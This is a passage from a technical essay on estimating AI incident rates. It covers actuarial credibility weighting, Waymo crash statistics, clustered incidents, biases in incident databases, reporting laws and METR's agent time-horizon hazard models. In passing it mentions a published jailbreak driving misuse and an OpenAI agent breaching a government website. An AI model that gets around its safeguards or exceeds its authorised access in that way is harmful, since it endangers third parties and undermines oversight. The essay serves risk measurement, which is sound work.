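A newly released model has almost no record, but its developer's earlier models give some idea of what to expect. Actuaries combine the two with credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × (the system's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate of similar systems)

The weight on the system's own record is Z = E / (E + K), where E is the system's exposure and K is the exposure at which its own record and the group average count equally. K is small when similar systems have very different rates, because the group average is then a poor guide, and large when their rates are nearly the same.

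This formula follows from Bayes' rule if incidents are Poisson and the true rates of similar systems follow a gamma distribution. A gamma distribution with parameters a and b has the same effect as an earlier record of a incidents in b units of exposure. Its mean is a/b and its standard deviation is √a / b. After k incidents in exposure E, the estimated rate is

(a + k) / (b + E),

which is the credibility formula with K = b.

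Suppose a developer's earlier models averaged 2 incidents per million tasks, with a standard deviation of 1 between models. Then a is 4 and b is 2 million tasks. The table shows the rate the developer should estimate for a new model, given different incident records.

| Tasks run | Incidents | Own rate per million | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0% | 2.0 |
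| 0.5 million | 3 | 6.0 | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 40 | 4.0 | 83% | 3.7 |

Three early incidents raise the estimate much less than the raw rate of 6.0 suggests, because a typical model would sometimes have three by chance. The method depends on the earlier models being comparable to the new one. For example, if the new model can send payments and the earlier ones could not, the earlier records contain nothing about wrongly sent payments.

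*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied credibility weighting to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate was 5.6 crashes per million miles. Austin's rate was 10.2, but its record received a weight of only 12%, so its blended estimate was 6.1. Phoenix, with the most miles, received a weight of 46%. These weights imply that K, the mileage at which a city's own record would receive a weight of 50%, is about 56 million miles.

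Austin's weight is low for a city with 74 crashes because Jang found that crash counts within each city varied far more between software versions and quarters than a Poisson process would produce. With only Poisson variation, the same method would have given Austin a weight of about 90%.

Some of the difference between cities may come from the mileage estimates. Waymo does not publish miles for the exact period, so Jang divided the total by each city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%, but its total mileage nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, when it accounted for about 11% of the four cities' new miles. Its true crash rate was therefore probably well below 10.2.

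Jang left out each of four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Partial pooling predicted much better than treating all cities as identical. A more elaborate version, which borrowed more from cities with similar streets and traffic, did no better than partial pooling alone, but Jang calculated that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage for it. AI forecasters who want to weight earlier models by their similarity to a new one will usually have fewer than twelve earlier models to learn from.

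Jang's forecasts for new cities may be too low. The median for Denver is 1.0 crash per million miles, although no existing city has a rate below 2.9. The forecast seems to leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the fitted rate by about six. An insurer who relied on the median could charge about a sixth of the right price.

### When updates change the rate

A single average can hide a change in safety. An older example on Waymo's site gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles. The latest total is about 80 in 271.3 million miles, so about 46 happened in the 200.2 million miles since then. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 crashes per million miles, a drop of 52%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 69%.

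A simple test for such a change compares each period's share of the events with its share of the exposure. The first period has 26% of the miles, so at a constant rate it should have about 26% of the crashes. It has 42%, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. A change in where the cars drove probably doesn't explain the drop, because the human benchmark for their routes barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.61. But Waymo sometimes revises its counting methods, which could account for part of the drop.

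A reliability-growth model describes the improvement with a curve. If the expected number of crashes grows in proportion to E^b, the two totals give b = ln(80/34) / ln(271.3/71.1), or 0.64. The current rate is b times the overall average, or 0.19 per million miles. For the next 100 million miles, this model predicts about 18 airbag crashes, compared with 23 from the rate since the first period and 29 from the overall average. Such a curve can fit any two totals exactly, so the totals can't show which forecast is best. To find out, a forecaster would need the date and mileage of each crash.

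Growth curves assume gradual improvement, but an update can make a system suddenly worse. Jang treats each software release as a new risk and gives each one its own effect on the crash rate. Waymo combines all releases in its main results, because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to detect a difference. It relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is safe.

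The right approach depends on the update and the type of incident. An update that gives an agent permission to delete files should restart the count for deleted files, because the old record contains no evidence about that risk, but an update that changes the wording of its answers probably should not. For cases in between, forecasters can give the old record less weight. Suppose an agent had 20 incidents in 10 million tasks before an update and none in 1 million tasks since. Pooling the two records gives 1.8 per million, and restarting gives an estimate of zero with an upper limit of 3 per million. Counting the old record at a tenth of its size, as 2 incidents in 1 million tasks, gives (2 + 0) / (1 + 1), or 1.0 per million.

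The developer should set the restart rule before looking at the incidents. Developers often release an update in response to a serious incident. If each such update restarts the count, the current version will nearly always have a clean record, even if the true rate never improves.

### When incidents come in clusters

Millions of people may use identical copies of one AI model, and all the copies share the same flaws. Incident counts then vary more than a Poisson process allows (overdispersion). One simple correction is to estimate φ, the variance of the counts divided by their mean, and multiply the standard error by √φ.

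Suppose an agent has 36 incidents in 12 million tasks, or 3.0 per million. The approximate Poisson interval is 2.0 to 4.0 per million. If the variance of the monthly counts is six times what a Poisson process would produce, the interval widens to 0.6 to 5.4, and the 36 incidents provide only as much information as six independent ones.

If the rate differs between releases but stays constant within each, a negative binomial model is suitable. It assumes that each release's rate comes from a gamma distribution, as in credibility weighting. With μ expected incidents per release, the variance of the count is μ + μ²/r, where a smaller r means rates that differ more between releases. If r is 4, the standard deviation of the rates is half their mean. With 100 expected incidents per release, the standard deviation of the count is then 51, compared with 10 under a Poisson model.

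Adding more users doesn't remove this extra variation. Running one release on a billion tasks will measure that release's rate almost perfectly, but the next release's rate could easily be 50% higher or lower. If one release has no incidents, that therefore supports a weaker claim about the developer's releases in general than about that release. The upper 95% limit on their average rate is 4.5 / E if r is 4 and 19 / E if r is 1, instead of 3 / E.

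Pluto and Tasche found a similar effect for borrowers who all depend on the same economy. If the values of the borrowers' assets have a correlation of 12%, the upper limit on the default rate for the 300 riskiest borrowers rises from 0.99% to 2.78%. Five years without a default lower it to 0.37%, because the bank has seen how its borrowers fare in five different years. For AI, a clean record over several releases and many kinds of use is stronger evidence than the same number of tasks run on one release in one month.

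Incidents can also cause further incidents, as when one hacked computer infects others. Insurers often model claims as a Poisson process, but this contagion has led some researchers to use a Hawkes process for cyberattacks. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, start from the formula

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ)),

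where λ₀ is the background rate and the sum covers all earlier attacks, at times Tᵢ. Each attack raises the rate by m, and the increase then fades at rate δ. On average an attack directly triggers n = m/δ others. If n is below 1, each background attack leads to 1 / (1 − n) attacks in total, including itself, and over long periods the interval for the rate is 1 / (1 − n) times as wide as the Poisson one. With n at 0.5, the interval is twice as wide. If n is 1 or more, the attacks can multiply without limit.

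Clusters can also come from a shared outside cause, such as the publication of a software vulnerability that many attackers then exploit. Boumezoued and colleagues simulated attacks with both contagion and outside shocks, using a true n of 0.71. Fitting a model without the outside shocks gave an estimate of 1.04, which wrongly suggests that attacks would multiply without limit, while including the shocks gave 0.69. In real attack data, using a better list of vulnerabilities nearly halved the estimated contagion.

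AI incidents could cluster because they share a cause or because one incident leads to others. If a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) leads to a thousand misuse cases in a week, the developer needs to block that prompt. If one agent's errors cause errors by other agents that rely on its work, the developer needs to separate them. The incident dates alone may fit both explanations, so records should include the cause of each incident where investigators know it.

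### Setting an insurance premium

To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the expected number of claims by their average cost, then adds expenses and a margin for unusually bad years. The expected number of claims can be very uncertain even with good exposure data. Jang cites a study that found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles. That is 0.08 bodily-injury claims per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.29. If the average bodily-injury claim cost $200,000, the insurer would have to charge 1.6 cents per mile to cover these claims, but anything from 0.2 to 5.7 cents would be consistent with the data.

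Crash reports can't simply replace claims. The 11 claims amount to 0.4 per million miles, while the crash rate in Jang's more recent data is about 13 times as high, mainly because many reported crashes are trivial. Jang argues that driverless cars lack the plentiful exposure and stable risk that the usual methods of setting premiums assume.

Clustering is a greater problem for insurers when many of their customers use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that all use one model, and each has a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. Now suppose that a shared flaw causes claims from 300 companies in one year out of fifty, and that other years average only four claims. The long-run average is still about ten, but an insurer with ten years of data has an 82% chance of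 never having seen a bad year. If it hasn't seen one and bases its premium on that data, it will charge less than half the expected cost.

Cyber insurers already face this combination of shared flaws and short records. Boumezoued and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the limits of cyber insurance to missing data, the difficulty of modeling the risk and the potential for catastrophic losses.

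Insurers can also decline to cover a risk that they can't estimate. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers that use them pay no claims for the excluded incidents, so they collect no loss data for pricing the risk later.

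## Estimating rates from incident databases

Driverless taxis have both compulsory crash reports and published mileage. For most other AI systems, the public record is a database of news stories, and nobody outside the developer knows the exposure. The expected number of reports is then

R = λ × E × p

where λ is the true incident rate, E is the exposure and p is the chance that an incident reaches the database. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each has the same independent chance of getting in, the reports follow a Poisson process too, with mean λEp. The likelihood of any count depends only on that product, so counting more reports cannot separate the three factors.

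### What a doubling of reports can mean

Suppose that AI agents run 100 million tasks in a year and cause 10 incidents per million tasks, and that 5% of those incidents reach a database. That gives 50 reports. The table shows four ways the number of reports could rise to 100 the next year.

| What changed | Incidents per million tasks | Million tasks | Chance of a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
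| Agents became more dangerous | 20 | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| People used them more | 10 | 200 | 5% | 100 |
| Journalists paid more attention | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| All three | 5 | 250 | 8% | 100 |

In the last row, reports have doubled even though the incident rate has halved.

Even rough knowledge of two factors can bound the third. If reports doubled while use at least tripled and the chance of an incident being reported did not fall, the incident rate fell by at least a third. If the chance of reporting stays constant, reports grow in proportion to the total number of incidents, even if nobody knows whether the database includes 2% of them or 20%.

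*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of total harm and exposure between two periods instead of estimating an absolute rate. When exposure is rising, a problem is "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if harm per unit is falling. When exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" if harm per unit is rising and "receding" if harm per unit is also falling. If the estimates are too vague to tell, the problem is "unclassifiable".

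The fifth label will often be the right one. Suppose the four estimates have independent errors, and each is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 with 95% confidence. An estimated doubling of harm per unit of exposure would then be consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 4.5-fold rise.

The count also depends on what one database entry contains. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which an AI system encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries describe many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Counting individual cases instead of entries gives 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

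### How the two main databases count

The AI Incident Database launched in 2020 as a collection of "harms or near harms". Its editors group all the news reports about one event under a single incident number. The numbering has now passed 1,780, judging by the database's *Chatbot developers* page.

The editors' own research affects how fast the database grows. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, compared with 108 that Atherton listed for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, where reports of manipulated videos around an election had led Atherton to search local news for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

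Many of the additions were also old. Of the first 119 dated incidents in that batch, only 41 happened between May and July, and 47 happened before 2026. A chart of incidents by the date they entered the database would show a surge in mid-2026, even though some of those incidents happened in earlier years. A chart by the date they happened would undercount the most recent months, because the records for those months are still incomplete.

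The other large source is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software compiles it from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models label each event as an incident if it caused harm, a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm, or unrelated news. The label changes if most of the articles about the event point to a different one.

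To merge duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one and uses a language model to check whether any of them describe the same event. Articles can be added to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to become separate entries. A lawsuit filed months after an injury can therefore count as a second incident.

The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on December 2, 2026, up from 18,935 on November 12, an increase of about 30 a day. Of the 17 most recent entries in December, six were hazards. One was a warning from Denmark's central bank, and another was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit. The total can therefore rise because officials talk more about AI risk. Two entries appear to cover the same cyberattack on the Canadian government, and one of them also covers an unrelated test on a simulated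 network in the UK.

Dates in the monitor tend to reflect when an incident was in the news rather than when it happened. For example, an entry dated November 9, 2026 describes exam cheating in South Korea that took place in 2023, according to the entry's summary.

The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning tools with language models in November 2024 and has been relabeling earlier records to match. A forecaster who downloads the data at different times can therefore get different counts for the same past year. Saving dated copies makes these revisions visible.

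News outlets also cover some harms more than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse ones. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. That share can't replace a rate per use, because it would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the harm had not changed.

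### What pooling the sources does to the total

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) combined both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. The study screened out hazards, merged records of the same event, and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. The monitor listed about 17,000 entries that month, so screening and merging removed nearly two thirds of them.

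| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Over 1,780 | Numbered entries in the AI Incident Database |
| 19,533 | Incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor, December 2026 |
| 9,001 | Incidents from three databases, after screening and merging |
| 1,901 | Those of the 9,001 that the study could match to company filings |

The 1,901 incidents in the last row, also cited in the study's title, are only those involving a company that had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. The study applied this filter because it examined whether companies had warned investors about each kind of harm, so 1,901 is not an estimate of the total number of incidents. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many records of misuse name no company that supplied or ran the AI system. An estimate of the share of AI harm due to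 criminals would therefore be far too low if it were based on the smaller set.

Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where they also had the date a database gave for the incident, that date was a median of 117 days later, and more than 485 days later in a quarter of cases. They also found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, which suggests that p would be much smaller without journalists.

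### Checking news reports against compulsory ones

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tests how well news-based counts track a more complete record. Public-health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and often describe an outbreak by its phase instead of giving an exact infection rate. The paper proposes six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

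California requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. These reports allowed Abraham and colleagues to compare 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, with 793 collision reports to the state from 2019 onward.

The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123. Shifting the news series by up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant, so late reporting alone does not explain the mismatch.

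The correlation is weak partly because the counts are small. The database has roughly one incident for every dozen collisions reported to the state. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each had an independent one-in-twelve chance of reaching the database, the correlation would be only about 0.43, even with no media bias. The observed correlation is lower still, which suggests that coverage is selective as well as sparse. The two sources also differ in scope, since the database includes incidents outside California, crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance features.

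Abraham and colleagues then assigned a phase to each month, using each source separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, and here it is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months, although its stated dates span 74.)

More than half of that disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months fell in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, but no month did under the state's records. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This agreement is better than the kappa value implies but still poor.

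The news record also did not reflect the largest change in the state's data. The driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average number of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before.

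For the four years with mileage data, December 2020 to November 2024, the database has 39 incidents and the state recorded 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Monthly counts were flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which would add up to a drop of about 1.1 over the four years. That drop is large compared with the average of 1.67 but not statistically significant, because a trend at least this steep, up or down, would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

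The paper suggests that the number of incidents reflects growing use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but this evidence is weak, especially because the miles were all driven in California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Over the longer period from 2014 to 2025, incidents rose by 44% every 37 months according to a negative binomial model, but a straight line fitted to the monthly counts showed no trend.

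### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the exposure

The paper's second case, which covers 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, has no official record to compare with. To measure exposure, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

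After these adjustments, the estimated risk shows a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when the half-life of the stars and several other settings were changed.

None of those checks tests whether stars are a good measure of exposure. GitHub users star a program because they like it or want to find it again, so stars don't measure how many deepfakes people make with it. People who use a commercial app or website may never visit GitHub. If deepfake production grew faster than stars, the method would count the difference as higher risk per use.

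The adjusted risk depends heavily on this proxy. In the last eight months of the data, incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest in the series, but the adjusted risk was back near its historical average because stars had also increased. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk really fell or stars merely grew faster than incidents. Under their rules, the whole period since March 2022 is "endemic and mitigated" in the six-phase version and "endemic and unmitigated" in a simpler three-phase version. They chose the second label because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

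Their main argument is that this choice required knowledge that was not in the counts. They conclude that models alone cannot determine the phase, and that panels of experts should do so with the models as one input. To demonstrate this for driverless cars, they read the incident reports without using California's data. They identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's first in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as the important turning points. The last two coincide with the period of greatest risk in the state's data.

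This approach is reasonable but a weak test. The people making the judgment already knew the industry's history and had compared the two records earlier in the same paper. They also assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. In doing so, they decided in advance whether the rate per mile had changed. A better test would ask experts to classify a recent period before its compulsory reports come out.

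Expert declarations can also feed back into the news. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### Correcting for late reports

Insurers face a similar delay because customers may file a claim months or years after an accident. At the end of each year, an insurer has to estimate how many accidents have happened but not yet led to a claim, based on how quickly claims arrived in the past.

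The same method works for AI incidents. For each quarter, the hypothetical table below shows how many of that quarter's incidents were in a database one, two and three quarters after the quarter began.

| Incidents that happened in | After one quarter | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Second quarter | 36 | 54 | |
| Third quarter | 20 | | |

Between the first and second columns, the combined count for the first two quarters grew from 66 to 99, a factor of 1.5. Between the second and third columns, the first quarter's count grew from 45 to 50, a factor of 1.11. If almost no reports arrive after that, the share known after one quarter is 1 / (1.5 × 1.11), or 60%. The 20 reports for the third quarter then imply about 20 / 0.6 = 33 incidents, and the 54 for the second quarter imply 60. The estimated drop between those two quarters is 44%, compared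 with 63% in the raw counts.

The correction multiplies the random error as well as the count. A Poisson count of 20 has a 95% interval of about 12 to 31 for its expected value, so the corrected interval is about 20 to 51, even if the 60% is exactly right. The factor can be large for very recent periods. Abraham and colleagues let it reach five for the latest month of deepfake data, at which point one extra news story adds five incidents to the estimate.

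Averaging the reporting delays of recent incidents makes reporting look faster than it is, because incidents with longer delays are not in the database yet. For example, every known incident from last month has a delay of less than a month. The table avoids this bias by measuring growth only in quarters old enough for that growth to have appeared.

The mean delay can also be misleading. For the driverless-car incidents, it was 170 days because a few entered the database years late, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days. Subtracting 170 days from every report date to estimate when the incidents happened would put most of them in the wrong month.

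The correction for reporting delay fails when the delay changes. Suppose 30 incidents happen in a quarter and editors start working faster, so the database has 90% of them after one quarter instead of the usual 60%. Dividing the 27 recorded incidents by the old 60% gives 45, which is 50% too high. If editors instead turn to a backlog of old cases and record only 30% of the new ones in that time, the same calculation gives 15, which is 50% too low. Delays in reporting deepfakes have changed by more than this, from often several years before 2019 to a median of one day since 2021.

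It also adds only reports that are late. Incidents that never reach the news stay out of the estimate however long the forecaster waits.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could raise p and make it more stable. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed AI-specific reporting duties in May 2026 and found them narrow and fragmented. The table also includes California's rules for driverless cars.

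| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Not required |
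| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Similar events to California's | Not required |
| California's driverless-car testing rules | Companies testing on public roads | Collisions, and yearly mileage | Yes |

The New York law did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Commission had also proposed in late 2025 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a lack of reports under Article 73 may only mean that the reporting duty has not begun. More reporting duties are likely. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government website, Australia announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports.

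Only the driverless-car rules provide the public measure of exposure needed to calculate a rate. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models to monitor them after release, which could produce usage data. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules specify no method for analyzing what providers collect. Adding the number of tasks, users or operating hours to each developer's reports would be a small change that greatly helps anyone estimating rates.

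### Why a new duty looks like a wave of incidents

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and 5% reach a news-based database, giving 50 reports. The next year a reporting law takes effect, companies report 60% of incidents, and the true number falls to 800. The official count is 480. Joining the two series would show an almost tenfold rise in incidents, although the true number fell by a fifth. A change-point test would detect a break with high confidence because the reporting process changed.

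The simplest protection is to keep compiling the news-based count by the old rules. In this example it would fall from 50 to 40, correctly showing the 20% drop. Comparing it with the official register would also show that the register records 12 times as many incidents, so the forecaster could multiply earlier news counts by 12 to make them comparable. This works only if the law does not change what journalists cover. A public register gives them new stories, so the news count may jump as well. Confidential reports, like those under the EU's rules, affect the news count less, but outside forecasters can't see them.

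Another check is to look at incidents so serious that they nearly always became public even before the reporting law. If deaths stay level while reports of minor harm multiply, the increase is more likely to come from the law than from a rise in incidents.

The jump may also last longer than a year, because companies take time to learn what they must report and their first filings may include old incidents. Deadlines shorten reporting delays, so any correction based on earlier delays will be too large. Abraham and colleagues recommend deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, depending on severity, and legal protection for companies that voluntarily report near misses. Both measures would improve the data but also raise the early counts. A forecaster should therefore treat the first year or two under a new duty as the start of a new series, and estimate trends only from reports made under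 the same rules.

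## Hazards within a single AI agent run

An incident rate averages over many uses of an AI system. Time-to-event models can also describe a single use, from when an agent starts a task until it finishes, fails or oversteps its limits. Time is then measured by progress through the task, and the data come from tests, which evaluators can repeat as often as their resources allow.

### What a time horizon measures

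METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the log-logistic survival function with human minutes in place of years. The parameter β sets how steeply success declines with task length t, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

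A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are tidier than most real work, because each is self-contained and a program can score the result.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR considers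 measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth continued on tasks where software can check the answer, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

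The doubling time of METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

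### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, or half-life. The 80% horizon is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 times h, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h.

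A constant hazard would make sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day of work has a 25% chance of completing two days of work. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well, since METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes give a ratio of 0.18 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

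People fit worse still. Human contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value at six hours.)

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model, so the hazard falls as the task goes on. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task but a similar shape parameter.

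With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, an agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant hazard implies. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 6%. Its 80% horizon is only 0.15 times its 50% horizon.

### Why one success curve fits every kind of hazard

The hazard may fall only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which is a form of frailty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mixture in a 2025 footnote.

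*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve reveals little about the hazard within a task. In its model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k). The difficulty Z varies from task to task, s sets the time scale, and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The curve that METR fits is the average of these probabilities over all tasks.

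Given a suitable spread of task difficulty, a log-logistic curve with steepness β or a Weibull curve with shape β can come from any within-task shape k of at least β. Hamilton's 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. More tasks with one run each would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

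Running each task more than once does help. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does:

(e^(−Z(t/s)^k))² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This length factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, because two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task. It is above 2 if the hazard falls and below 2 if it rises. An evaluator can find the factor by plotting both curves and measuring the horizontal distance between them.

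The table shows three cases that share one success curve, with β = 0.8, for tasks at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within a task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33.3% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36.5% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43.1% |

Runs of the same task agree most in the last row. A rising hazard alone would make success drop sharply with task length, so tasks must vary widely in difficulty for the average to match the flatter observed curve. When difficulty varies that widely, a run's success depends mostly on which task it is.

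### What the repeated runs show

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and share 155. No model in either release had a 95% interval for the length factor entirely above 2, so the repeated runs give no evidence of a falling hazard.

For the five best models in the older release, the whole interval lay below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. GPT-5's factor was 1.23, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45. These estimates used only pairs of runs that METR started in different batches, because runs started together might share a fault.

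The results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten best models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below 2. With all pairs of runs included, nine of the ten models had intervals below 2. But none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human contractors.

The estimates rest on several assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify:

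- Runs of one task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If they share other causes of success or failure, the method is biased towards finding a rising hazard.
- Long tasks have the same spread of Z as short ones.
- METR did not choose which tasks to rerun in a way that depends on the results and distorts the comparison.
- The success curve really is log-logistic.
- A one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one.

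Zhao's test found no extra correlation within batches, but in simulations it detected a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Evaluators could settle this by cutting one task at several points and running each piece repeatedly.

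The proof shows that a success curve cannot establish that agents become more reliable as they work, but the estimates suggesting that they become less reliable are still tentative.

### Forecasting high reliability

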